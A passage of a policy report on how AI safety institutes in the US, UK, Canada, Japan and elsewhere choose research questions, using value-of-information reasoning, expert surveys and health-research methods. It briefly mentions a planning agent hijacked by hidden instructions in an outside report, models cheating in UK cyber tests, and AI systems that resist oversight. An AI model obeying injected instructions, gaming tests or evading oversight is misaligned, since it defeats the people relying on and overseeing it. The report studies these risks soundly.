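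The evaluation question was how far the institute and its consortium of outside organisations were meeting their goals. NIST planned to examine three things:

- whether the institute's guidelines and other products matched what stakeholders needed;
- how wide a range of stakeholders took part;
- how much progress the consortium was making on a new science of AI measurement.

This is programme evaluation, which the UK institute's research agenda lacks. But the design was weak, because an institute could attract many stakeholders and satisfy them without making any AI system safer, particularly if the stakeholders included companies that preferred lenient guidelines. NIST didn't propose to check whether developers had changed their models. Its programme office would carry out the evaluation with the institute's staff, who would be judging their own work.

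NIST was more candid about obstacles in the plan. It expected more public scrutiny of AI and difficulty reaching agreements with outside organisations quickly enough. Evidently, an institute that relies on voluntary access can admit this publicly.

It is unclear whether NIST carried out the evaluation. The Commerce Secretary gave the institute a new name and mandate in June 2025, eight months into the fiscal year that the plan covered. By then, an evaluation against the old goals would have been of limited use, though it could still have shown which of the institute's methods were worth keeping.

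The next opportunity was the plan for fiscal year 2027, due in February 2026. On 4 December, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Evaluation* page still listed the 2027 plan as "under review" and the 2028 plan as "under development". Such delays are common among large agencies, most of which had no current plan in late October.

The centre would also have more competition for a place in the new plan. The 14 evaluations for 2025 came from nine bureaus, including the Census Bureau, the patent office and the weather and oceans agency. Those bureaus now share three to five priority questions. A question about AI testing might still be included because AI is a presidential priority.

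If Commerce did include the centre, NIST could draw on a report it has published, which sketches how to evaluate whether AI standards promote innovation, reduce harm and increase public trust. The centre helps to develop such standards, so studying their effects would test more of its work than counting its reports would.

### Bills before Congress

The main bills on advanced AI would place most of their reporting duties on developers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require model documentation, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The lawmakers' summary, as reported there, does not mention a research plan for a government body.

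The bill's sponsors have since revised it, and two other proposals have followed, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. Like the centre, that regulator would have no duty of its own to publish a research plan unless Congress gave it one.

A separate bill from Obernolte would establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, compared with the "up to $10 million" that Congress provided for 2026. Roll Call mentions a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, but no duty to publish research priorities. Saxena's *11 AI Bills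 Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Obernolte thought $20 million was too little for the centre's responsibilities and proposed an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet know exactly how much money the centre needed. A ranked list of the centre's research questions, with the staff and computing power each would take, would have helped the committee choose between the two figures.

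## What have the other institutes and their international network published?

Among the other members of the international network, Canada has published the most detailed research questions, in a funded call for proposals with deadlines. Japan has explained most clearly who sets its institute's priorities. The network listed five open questions about model testing in February 2026, and by July its members had published answers to at least three of them.

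### Canada

The Canadian AI Safety Institute began in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years. It is part of the federal industry department. The government directs some of the institute's research projects through the National Research Council, and has given C$27 million to CIFAR, a research charity, to fund projects that academics propose.

The institute's three research priorities for 2025–26 were to assess the risks of AI systems, study how the systems work and interact with the real world, and find new ways to make them safer. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in Parliament, lists these priorities and reports that work had begun on all three. That shows little about the institute's progress, because almost any AI safety project would fit one of them. The 13 government-directed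 projects covered subjects such as deepfake detection, robots and autonomous agents, but the briefing doesn't state their research questions.

In another briefing, also called a *Question Period Note*, the government said the institute would consult "a diverse set of stakeholders" as it developed its priorities. The 2025 briefing mentions working with companies, academics and civil society, but not what any of them recommended.

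The research call, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), is much more specific. It lists 20 topics, all written as questions. Social scientists and humanities scholars at Canadian universities had from 3 October to 14 November to propose a project, and each project could receive up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years.

A small team could make progress on some of these questions, such as how people are adopting watermarks and other techniques that show where digital content came from. Researchers could survey users and count the platforms that have the techniques switched on. Other questions are too broad for a C$140,000 project to settle, such as how to address global inequalities in the governance of advanced AI. CIFAR also welcomed topics that weren't on the list, so no one was committed to answering any particular question.

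CIFAR published the weights that its reviewers, a research council and outside experts, would give to each criterion:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Potential societal impact | 35% |
| Originality and significance | 25% |
| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% |
| Feasibility | 15% |
| Mix of disciplines in the team | 10% |

The UK institute's agenda also has criteria, but it doesn't say how to trade them off against each other. Here, applicants can see that impact counts for more than twice as much as feasibility. But the weights rank proposals rather than research questions. If the best proposals were all about deepfakes, they would get all the money, even though nobody had decided that the question about jobs mattered less.

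CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects but funded eight, Davidson (2026) reported in March in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*. Eight projects at the maximum award would cost C$1.12 million, so the average award must have been close to the maximum. The winners must report their main findings after a year and again within 45 days of finishing, so the first reports should arrive around the spring of 2027.

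CIFAR's account of its first year, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), is mostly a count of activity, with totals of 12 projects and C$2.4 million. One project is the Toronto-based Vector Institute's study of how reliable and accurate 11 leading AI models are. CIFAR has since invited bids for up to three longer-term research networks, with a deadline of 21 April 2026 (Memorial University, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*, 2026).

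Canada therefore has a five-year budget and a series of dated calls, but the calls don't form a multi-year list of questions. The only research agenda on the institute's home page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, is one it wrote with other members of the network.

### Japan

Twelve ministries and agencies take part in Japan's institute, along with five research and technology organisations. According to Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), a council led by the Cabinet Office handles government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee chaired by the institute's director reviews the institute's projects. The ministries give the institute directives, and the institute works out how to test for safety and what the standards should be.

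With so many ministries involved, someone in government is likely to want the answer to each question the institute studies. But the institute may have trouble refusing a ministry's requests. It already runs working groups with companies on healthcare, robotics, data quality and certification, and in March 2026 its director, Akiko Murakami, invited ministries to consider setting up more groups in their own fields.

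The institute publishes a report every year. For the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) gives four areas of emphasis: testing methods and guides, standards and certification, international cooperation, and work with industry and society. It also lists four directions for the future:

- establish metrics for AI safety;
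- develop the ability to test AI in-house;
- collect, analyse and share information about AI;
- lead international cooperation.

These are all tasks rather than questions. But the yearly report makes them easier to follow up because it dates each product, such as an open-source testing tool released in September 2025. A reader of the next report can check whether the metrics exist.

Murakami's (2026) slides for the March meeting, *2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* ("On the direction of activities from fiscal year 2026"), are more concrete. In December 2025 the prime minister had ordered that the institute be drastically strengthened, with a target of 200 staff to match Britain's. Murakami says the institute will start making its own safety measures and running its own tests, and will extend its work from chatbots and similar systems to AI agents and robots.

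She gives an example for each. In one, a care robot guiding someone in a wheelchair through a building has to find a route that avoids the escalator, though the same robot may ride it with a child, holding the child's hand. In the other, a company's planning agent reads an outside report containing hidden instructions and sends out a shipment that nobody approved. Either example could easily become a priority question. For the first, the institute could ask how often robots on the market choose the escalator when guiding a wheelchair user, and what failure rate would justify a warning to hospitals.

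Japan's institute has also ranked issues publicly, though on a small scale. In October 2025 it set up a task force with about ten companies to discuss its testing tool. The task force identified three main issues, prioritized two and postponed the third until fiscal year 2026, according to the summary by Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). It also decided that companies first need comprehensive guidelines, with testing tools as one way to meet them.

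### The other institutes and the EU AI Office

Singapore hosted the 2025 conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities for the whole field. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) ends with the institute's own, shorter list of gaps: tests for particular sectors such as healthcare and law, ways to compare results between systems used in different settings, and reliable methods for analysing the long logs that AI agents produce. The institute doesn't rank these or say which it will work on. It has tested agents jointly with South Korea's institute, and both countries support the network's agenda on AI-generated content.

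France's institute, INESIA, opened on 31 January 2025 and brings together four existing bodies. One of them, the national testing laboratory LNE (2025), had already run more than 1,500 tests of AI systems. Searches in French and English turned up no roadmap or research agenda for INESIA itself.

Australia has contributed through joint work. It led the agenda on AI-generated content with Canada, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025). Its institute also helped write the network's guide to automated tests.

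The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Someone has to decide how much testing is enough. The office helped write a paper on how tests can provide useful information about risks without being too burdensome, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). This comes close to a good priority question because the office could use the answer in its enforcement.

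The European Commission's AI Office contracts out some of its research. *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*, a notice from the consultancy Technopolis Group, announces a contract to develop risk models and tests that will support enforcement of the AI Act. The office also does some testing itself. In July 2025, it was one of three members that tested the hacking abilities of AI agents in the network's third joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

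### The network's agenda on AI-generated content

The network's first shared research agenda was a list of questions about synthetic content, meaning text, sound, images and video made by AI. When the network launched in November 2024, chaired by the United States, NIST announced more than $11 million in research funding commitments for the agenda. Members revised the agenda using comments from outside experts and published it in July 2025.

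The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* has four main questions:

- How can researchers test and improve the safeguards that stop models from producing harmful content, such as sexual images of real people?
- How can they test the techniques that show where content came from?
- How is synthetic content spreading, how are people using those techniques, and what are the effects of both on society?
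- What else could support or improve the techniques?

These contain 15 narrower topics, some of them specific enough for a single study. For instance, developers can hide a statistical watermark in the text a model writes, but translating the text removes existing watermarks. A researcher with a new watermark can translate a few thousand passages and check whether a detector still recognises them. Another topic, the effect of synthetic content on public trust around the world, would take far longer to study.

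The members didn't rank the questions, and the agenda isn't binding. Nine of the ten promised only to use it as a reference when planning their work. The United States, which chaired the launch, isn't among the nine.

Even so, the list had some influence. CIFAR's call for proposals, three months later, repeats two of the list's questions almost word for word. Supporters of learning agendas hope for roughly this kind of quick move from list to funding call. The evidence would be stronger if another country had taken up the questions, because Canada led the work on the agenda and presumably cared about them already.

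### Five open questions about model testing

In December 2025 the American centre hosted the network's other members and a group of AI companies in San Diego. The resulting list, published in February 2026, contains eight points of agreement and five open questions about testing.

Most of the points of agreement are hard to dispute, for example that testers should know why they are running a test, describe their methods, report how uncertain the results are, and check whether safeguards work in different languages. The open questions are more useful to an outsider because they show what the institutes and companies hadn't been able to settle.

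The members also have different reasons for taking part. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American centre's aims include technical practices that "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. These differences may be one reason why the questions are about how to test models, not which dangers to investigate first, since governments can agree on measurement methods more easily than on threats.

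Members of the network had published answers to three of the questions by the time it met in Seoul in July, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

| Open question in February 2026 | Who answered by July | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Should tests start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could cause harm? | Nobody in the UK summary, but the EU AI Office has written a related post | Whether every test needs one |
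| What should testers prioritise? | France | Whether cheaper versions of tests are good practice |
| What information should testers share? | Canada | How much of a test to keep secret |
| How flexible should templates for test reports be? | Nobody directly | How much a template should fix in advance |
| How should testers assess whole AI systems, beyond the model? | Singapore | Tests for particular sectors, comparing results, analysing logs |

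The EU post may be a fourth answer. Canada's institute cites it on choosing which opportunities or risks to test a model against, a topic that overlaps with the question about risk models.

The Singapore institute advises testers to copy the real product as closely as they can, including its memory and the tools it connects to, while keeping the test away from live systems. Its reason is that people rarely use a model on its own. They use a product built around one, with its own data, filters and tools. A model might invent a historical date, but a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay the wrong refund.

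It also explains why a good measure for one system can be misleading for another. If an agent has to follow a fixed procedure, testers can check that it used the right tools in the right order. An agent with more freedom may reach the same result by another route, so testers should check the result itself, such as whether the agent updated a file correctly. They should also compare what the agent did with what it claims to have done. To set pass marks, the institute suggests naming some failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and otherwise comparing the system with an earlier version or with human performance.

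The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours openness by default, with selective disclosure of dangerous details. Testers should report what they measured and how, the model's exact settings, and any connection they have to its developer. The institute gives an example of why a score alone isn't enough. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. Another model that scores 87 may be no better, because the ranges overlap. The post also concludes that report templates must be flexible enough to cover different kinds of tests, but this does little to settle what evaluators should share.

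France's institute took the question about limited resources, and recommended that testers begin with the decision their work will inform.

As a trial of publishing questions, this went fairly well. Three institutes each published an answer within five months, although the February list set no deadlines, and anyone can see which questions remain unanswered. But Canada and Singapore answered with advice drawn from experience and existing work, and neither reports a new experiment designed to settle its question. Each post gives one institute's view, which the other members haven't necessarily adopted.

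### The network's first guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide, *Best Practice*, in time for the Seoul meeting. The guide is for outside testers who assess models for governments and businesses. It covers automated tests, often graded by another AI model, and assumes that the testers are using tests somebody else built.

Much of the advice is about comparing models fairly. Testers should always grade different models' answers by the same rules. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt depends on what they want to know. If they want each model's best performance, a prompt that suits one model could make another look weaker than it is. The guide also warns that automation can push testers towards testing whatever a machine can easily score. They should check the automatic grades against human ones on a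 sample of answers.

The guide builds on NIST's draft on automated benchmarks. It leaves open whether versions of tests that use less computing power are good practice, which matters to any institute short of money.

Its list of exclusions is long. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) summarises them:

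- building new tests, and interpreting the results of any test;
- attacks on a model's safeguards;
- tests of AI agents;
- assessments that need specialist expertise;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do;
- studies of how much AI improves people's performance;
- open-world tests, a newer method.

Much of the UK institute's research agenda falls under these headings. Its simulated hacking attacks test agents, and its planned study of unskilled hackers would measure how much AI improves their performance. The network reasonably began with the kind of test that new testers are likely to run first. Many of the guide's practices also apply to agents, and the UK institute says the network's members will pay particular attention to agents next.

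### How the institutes compare

The table below uses the elements that section 312 requires, with data and methods combined. One column covers six members, but it describes only the joint agenda on synthetic content. Network members set their own priorities, so the column doesn't show what their national plans contain.

None of these documents includes everything the American law requires. The widest gap is in the last row, where the only planned evaluation of an institute's own work is the one the Commerce Department proposed for fiscal year 2025.

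| Element | United Kingdom | United States | Canada | Japan | Australia, EU, France, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2025 research agenda | Several, including a research blog, a budget request and Commerce's 2025 evaluation plan | 2025 call for proposals | 2025 status report and March 2026 slides | Joint agenda on synthetic content |
| Questions | Mostly objectives, a few questions | 21 questions | 20 topics written as questions | Four directions, no questions | Four questions with 15 topics |
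| Data and methods | Detailed methods, some data sources | Methods for some projects | Applicants propose their own | Example test scenarios | Suggested approaches |
| Obstacles | Technical difficulties | Public scrutiny, slow agreements with outside bodies | None | Pace of change, coordination between countries | Technical difficulties |
| Steps | Planned studies, in no order | Yearly targets for test reports | Dates for awards and reports | Build safety measures and in-house testing | Suggested research, with nobody assigned |
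| Consultation | Promised in 2023 | Comments by email | Promised in a ministerial briefing | Company task force on the testing tool | Outside comments at the November 2024 meeting |
| Evaluation of own work | None | One planned for fiscal year 2025 | None | Yearly report on activities | None |

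## How can an institute decide which questions come first?

An institute should start with questions that it can answer at a reasonable cost and whose answers are likely to change an important decision. Decision theorists define an answer's value of information as how much knowing it beforehand is expected to improve a decision. Nobody can calculate this precisely for most questions about AI, but an institute can use even rough estimates to identify plausible-looking tests that aren't worth running. Expert surveys and conferences are easier to organise, but they can produce a very different ranking.

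### The value of information

Let U be the payoff from an action, which also depends on some fact that the decision-maker doesn't know. The value of learning that fact for certain is:

E[max over actions of U] − max over actions of E[U]

E is the expected value, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the fact and then picks the best action, while in the second they pick one action without knowing the fact. The difference can't be negative, because someone who learns a fact can always ignore it.

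In an invented example, a government must decide whether to require a safeguard on a new AI model. The safeguard costs £10 million and removes the danger completely. The model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would cause a loss of £200 million without the safeguard.

If the government can't test the model, it should require the safeguard, because that costs 10, while going without it has an expected cost of 0.1 × 200 = 20. If the government could find out for certain whether the model was dangerous, it would need the safeguard only 10 per cent of the time, at an expected cost of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Knowing for certain is therefore worth 10 − 1 = 9.

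Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of safe ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous. The test would flag 170 models (80 dangerous and 90 safe) and clear 830, including 20 dangerous ones. A cleared model has a 2.4 per cent chance of being dangerous and an expected loss of 4.8, which is less than the safeguard's cost of 10, so the government can skip the safeguard. Safeguards on the flagged models cost 1,700, and the 20 missed models cause losses of 4,000. That comes to 5.7 per model instead of 10, so the test is worth 4.3 per model.

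Suppose the test has the same specificity but only 50 per cent sensitivity. It clears 860 models, 50 of which are dangerous. A cleared model now has an expected loss of 11.6, more than the safeguard costs. The government should therefore require the safeguard whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing.

A model flagged by the weaker test has a 36 per cent chance of being dangerous, up from 10 per cent, but officials would have required the safeguard anyway. If they trusted the test and waived the safeguard for every model it cleared, the average cost would rise to 11.4, which is worse than not testing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that the value of information is an upper bound, and that people who use the information badly will gain less.

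### What this means for ranking

A question has no value if no decision depends on its answer, so it belongs at the bottom of the list, however interesting it is. This applies to a lot of respectable research. For example, if officials had already settled on their response to a model's hacking ability, an institute could measure that ability more precisely every month without affecting any decision.

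An institute can also use the calculation to choose between running a test and improving it. In the example, raising the sensitivity from 50 to 57 per cent achieves nothing, but each percentage point above 57 is worth about 0.19. An institute with a weak test may therefore do better to spend a year improving its methods, even though it would publish fewer results in the meantime.

The value of perfect knowledge is an upper limit on the value of any study. No study of the example model can be worth more than 9, so the institute can reject one that costs 12 without working out how accurate it would be. Health economists use the same shortcut. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy*, a study of treatments for a pituitary tumour, describes multiplying the upper limit for one patient by the number of patients who will face the choice. If a government faced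 the same decision about 20 models a year, perfect knowledge would be worth 180 a year and the better test would be worth 86.

Ranking risks by severity helps an institute estimate what is at stake, but it doesn't settle which questions to research first. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated 24 risks and gave each more than a 5 per cent likelihood of catastrophic harm, even if organisations took cost-effective precautions. But a grave risk may raise few useful research questions if everyone already agrees on the remedy, while a smaller risk may raise a question that a minister needs answered by next month.

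### Where the calculation fails

The probabilities are the most obvious weakness. The example assumed a 10 per cent chance of danger, but experts on AI risk disagree by much more than a few percentage points. Here is the same example with other probabilities:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of test with 80% sensitivity | Value of test with 50% sensitivity |
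|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No safeguard | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5% | Either | 9.5 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| 10% | Safeguard | 9.0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 20% | Safeguard | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |

The tests are worth most when the decision is close. An official who puts the chance of danger at 5 per cent should pay up to 6.7 for the better test, while one who puts it at 20 per cent should pay nothing and require the safeguard without testing. Two people who agree about a test's accuracy can therefore disagree about whether to run it, because they start from different estimates of the danger.

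One response is to use ranges. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an assessor could put a model's chance of producing inaccurate information at between 25 and 50 per cent, instead of giving a single figure. An institute could calculate a question's value at both ends of such a range. If the value is high throughout, the dispute doesn't affect the ranking. Otherwise, the institute knows which estimate to work on. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) similarly recommends directing experiments at the uncertain estimates that most affect the upper bound on the risk, or at the disagreements between experts that matter most.

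The formula covers only the outcomes and actions that somebody thought to list, so unplanned discoveries are harder to include. When the UK institute found models cheating in all its tests of cyber capability, it learned something about how far to trust the scores. A calculation based only on what officials would learn from the scores would have missed this. An institute can reserve part of its time for unranked exploratory work, but it should limit that share because any researcher can claim that a favourite project might turn up a surprise.

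The value of an answer also depends on who uses it. In the example, the government could require the safeguard, but most AI safety institutes have no such power and the developer decides. Suppose the developer would bear only 50 of the 200 loss and the public would bear the rest. Without a test, the developer skips the safeguard, because it costs 10 and the developer's own expected loss is 5. Society's expected loss is then 20. With the weaker test, the developer has reason to add the safeguard to flagged models, which lowers society's expected cost to 11.4. The test therefore saves society 8.6, although it was worth nothing when the government could require the safeguard.

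An institute can't rank its questions until it has identified who will act on the answers. If it serves ministers, developers and foreign governments, it may get a different ranking for each, and no formula can determine whose decisions matter most.

### A trial of the method in cancer research

Cancer researchers have tried these calculations on real proposals. In *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018) worked with SWOG, an American network that runs cancer trials. They estimated the value of nine proposed trials by simulating each trial's possible results and comparing the treatment decisions doctors would make with and without those results. The committee that reviews proposals scored each trial before and after seeing the estimates.

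The committee changed its scores for eight of the nine trials, and the order of the proposals changed, but no trial switched between approval and rejection. The estimates ranged from minus $2.1 billion to $16.46 billion. The trial with the highest estimate kept its score of 4.00, on a scale where 5 is the worst, and ended up tied for last place. Carlson and colleagues found no statistical link between the estimates and the changes in scores, so the committee may have reacted to the extra discussion as much as to the estimates.

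Reviewers may have had good reasons to resist. Some investigators complained that their trials were rated lower because the drugs were expensive. The estimates included the cost of treatment, which is presumably why some were negative. Doctors might adopt a drug that works but costs more than its benefits are worth. At the end, 42 per cent of the committee members who answered a survey supported adding the method to their reviews, 41 per cent were neutral and 17 per cent were opposed.

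An AI safety institute would find the calculation harder. Carlson and colleagues had cancer registries, survival data and planned sample sizes, and they assumed that a trial's results would stay relevant for ten years, whereas a test of an AI model may be out of date within months. But they also list four factors that determine a trial's value, and an institute can judge these without doing the full calculation: how likely the current decision is to be wrong, how much new information the study will collect, how much harm a wrong decision would do, and how many people it would affect.

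### The French institute's advice

INESIA, the French institute, has published advice for testers who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. According to the UK AI Security Institute, INESIA recommends that testers first establish what decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. It then advises them to begin with light tests, to find out quickly whether there is any sign of a problem that deserves a closer look.

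This advice applies the idea of value of information without the arithmetic. Testers who followed it would reject the weaker test in the example as soon as they asked what officials would do with a clean result, and they wouldn't need to agree on an exact probability.

The advice is better for eliminating questions than for ordering those that remain. If one test could change a rule on model security and another could change a rule on fraud, both qualify, and the institute still has to compare the stakes. Starting with light tests is also risky if testers stop when they find nothing. A quick test that misses half the dangerous models gives little reassurance, so testers need to know roughly how often it misses before they move on.

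### The expert survey

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has published the most detailed ranking. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical AI safety and security into 105 areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, it asked researchers to rate these areas and encouraged them to rate only the ones they knew.

For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale of 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

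| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, persuade or recognise their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
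| 4 | Tools for monitoring what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

There are too few ratings to support the exact order. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the area would have dropped to third. The fourth and sixth places are more reliable because more people rated those areas and largely agreed. Two of the 15 areas that the survey lists as most promising also score below 4 for tractability, the survey's own minimum.

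O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to take their survey, and 53 did. Of the 43 who described themselves, about half were academics, 84 per cent worked mainly in computing or machine learning, and only one worked mainly for a government. Participants rated areas in which they had expertise, so they may have favoured their own work, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether they had because the survey was anonymous.

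The survey's ranking also left out 29 areas because too few people had rated them, including every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research were also left out, though the UK institute's directors chose that subject for their warning to the Prime Minister in November 2026. An institute that based its priorities on the survey would have had no ranking for those tests.

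Access control, which includes stopping outsiders from getting into AI systems, shows how much the definitions matter. It scored higher on importance than all but a handful of areas, but came 44th because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years. The American centre spends roughly twice that over the same period on its current budget. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments are well placed to pay for this kind of long, expensive work, but a government body that copied their main ranking would put access control well down its list.

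The survey also included no question about how anyone would use the research results. An area can score highly on both statements even if its next study would not change any decision, for instance because developers have already agreed to take the necessary precautions.

### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of the first of two conferences that Singapore has held to agree on priorities for technical research. A planning committee of eight, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, oversaw the document. It sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems in use. A May 2025 report by O'Brien and colleagues lists the *Consensus* among the overviews of the field that don't try to rank research directions.

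*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) builds on the first edition and draws on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI risks, and on other recent lists of priorities. The organisers sent a draft to a steering committee and all the conference participants, then revised it several times using written comments and discussions. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the conference on 18 and 19 May. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes.

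The new edition adds a fourth area, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse. It also singles out three priorities that recent events have made critical:

- preventing and withstanding the growing number of misuse incidents;
- making open-weight models safe, now that they are close behind the best closed ones;
- finding ways to test and control AI systems that resist oversight.

These are in no stated order, and each covers dozens of possible projects. The document then lists priorities under seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, again without scores. An institute could justify almost all of its existing work by pointing to some part of the list.

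Drafting by consensus encourages this, since participants can more easily agree to add a topic than to rank somebody else's topic below their own. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, complain more generally that consensus methods in medical research tend to lack transparency and may give special interests too much influence. The Singapore organisers named their contributors, which helps, but readers can't tell which proposals the companies opposed or what the organisers cut.

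The 2026 edition is most useful for ranking questions where it explains what is holding a field back. It describes the science on child sexual abuse material as comparatively mature and says the main constraint is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. An institute could reasonably conclude that another detection study would achieve less than finding out why companies don't use the existing tools.

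### What a government should do itself

A valuable question may still be a poor choice for an institute if somebody else would answer it sooner or more cheaply. The UK institute's criteria include a version of this consideration. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues set out fuller criteria in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* for deciding who should design a given model test. They first ask who is able to design it, which depends on expertise, money, and access to the model and to secret information. Among those who are able, they prefer whoever can work fastest and has no interest in a favourable result. A government can accept a test from a less independent source if it can check that the test works.

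They apply this to three cases:

- **Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons.** Testers may need classified information and deep access to the model, so government bodies should design the test themselves.
- **Whether a model helps people misuse biology using unclassified information.** Government should fund several outside groups, and perhaps require companies to develop tests that others can verify.
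- **Whether ordinary users can get a model to help with cyberattacks.** Many outsiders have the skills and don't need special access, so the recommendation is the same as for unclassified biology.

Thurnherr and colleagues admit that the answers will change with the technology and differ between countries. The criteria also apply to questions that somebody has already chosen, so they are best used after a ranking, to sort the top questions into work for the institute's own staff and work it can pay others to do. A question shouldn't move up the list just because only a government could answer it.

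### A procedure from health research

Health researchers have much more experience choosing questions in public. The James Lind Alliance, a British body founded in 2003, supports partnerships in which patients, carers and health professionals agree on ten research priorities for a condition. More than 200 partnerships have used its method.

*What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps in such a partnership. A steering group runs a survey to collect questions, sorts the replies into a list of 40 to 70, and uses a second survey to cut this to 20 or 30. Participants in a workshop then agree on the top ten. The organisers publish the result, try to persuade funders and researchers to take it up, and monitor what happens. During the process, as *Ideometrics* explains, they also check the questions against existing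 evidence and remove any that researchers have already answered.

This brings in questions that researchers tend to overlook. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* compared research on kidney dialysis with patients' top ten priorities and found that only 17.4 per cent of published studies addressed any of them. None of the 70 studies that funders were supporting dealt with itching, one of the patients' priorities.

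The partnerships have been less successful at getting the research done. The James Lind Alliance's *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research* found that 17 per cent of top-ten priorities had led to funded research. The figure rises to 45 per cent with a much looser definition of progress. Some of those studies might have gone ahead anyway, so even 17 per cent may overstate the partnerships' effect.

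Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships to find out what helped priorities lead to research. Many priorities were too broad to study, so somebody had to turn them into research questions and find a suitable funder. Partnerships seemed to do better when their members had committed to this work. A partnership on Lyme disease couldn't recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group because the condition's chronic form is so contested. Seven years later, no British research had addressed its priorities.

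A network of children's emergency departments had better results with a different method. In 2015 its members chose their priorities through two rounds of surveys, without input from patients or families. They have since addressed most of those priorities in studies across several hospitals, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*. The network ran its own research programme, so it didn't have to persuade outsiders to take up its questions. Its members may also have chosen questions they already planned to study.

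Like the emergency network, an AI safety institute has its own researchers and budget. It could still borrow the first half of the James Lind method and ask hospitals, banks, police forces and victims of AI-enabled fraud what they need to know. In the United States, it could do this during the consultation that the Evidence Act requires. The institute would then have to turn the replies into questions it could answer, a step the health partnerships often left to others.

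### How the methods would rank the same questions

| Question | Starting from the decision | Expert survey | 2026 Singapore Consensus | Who should do the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
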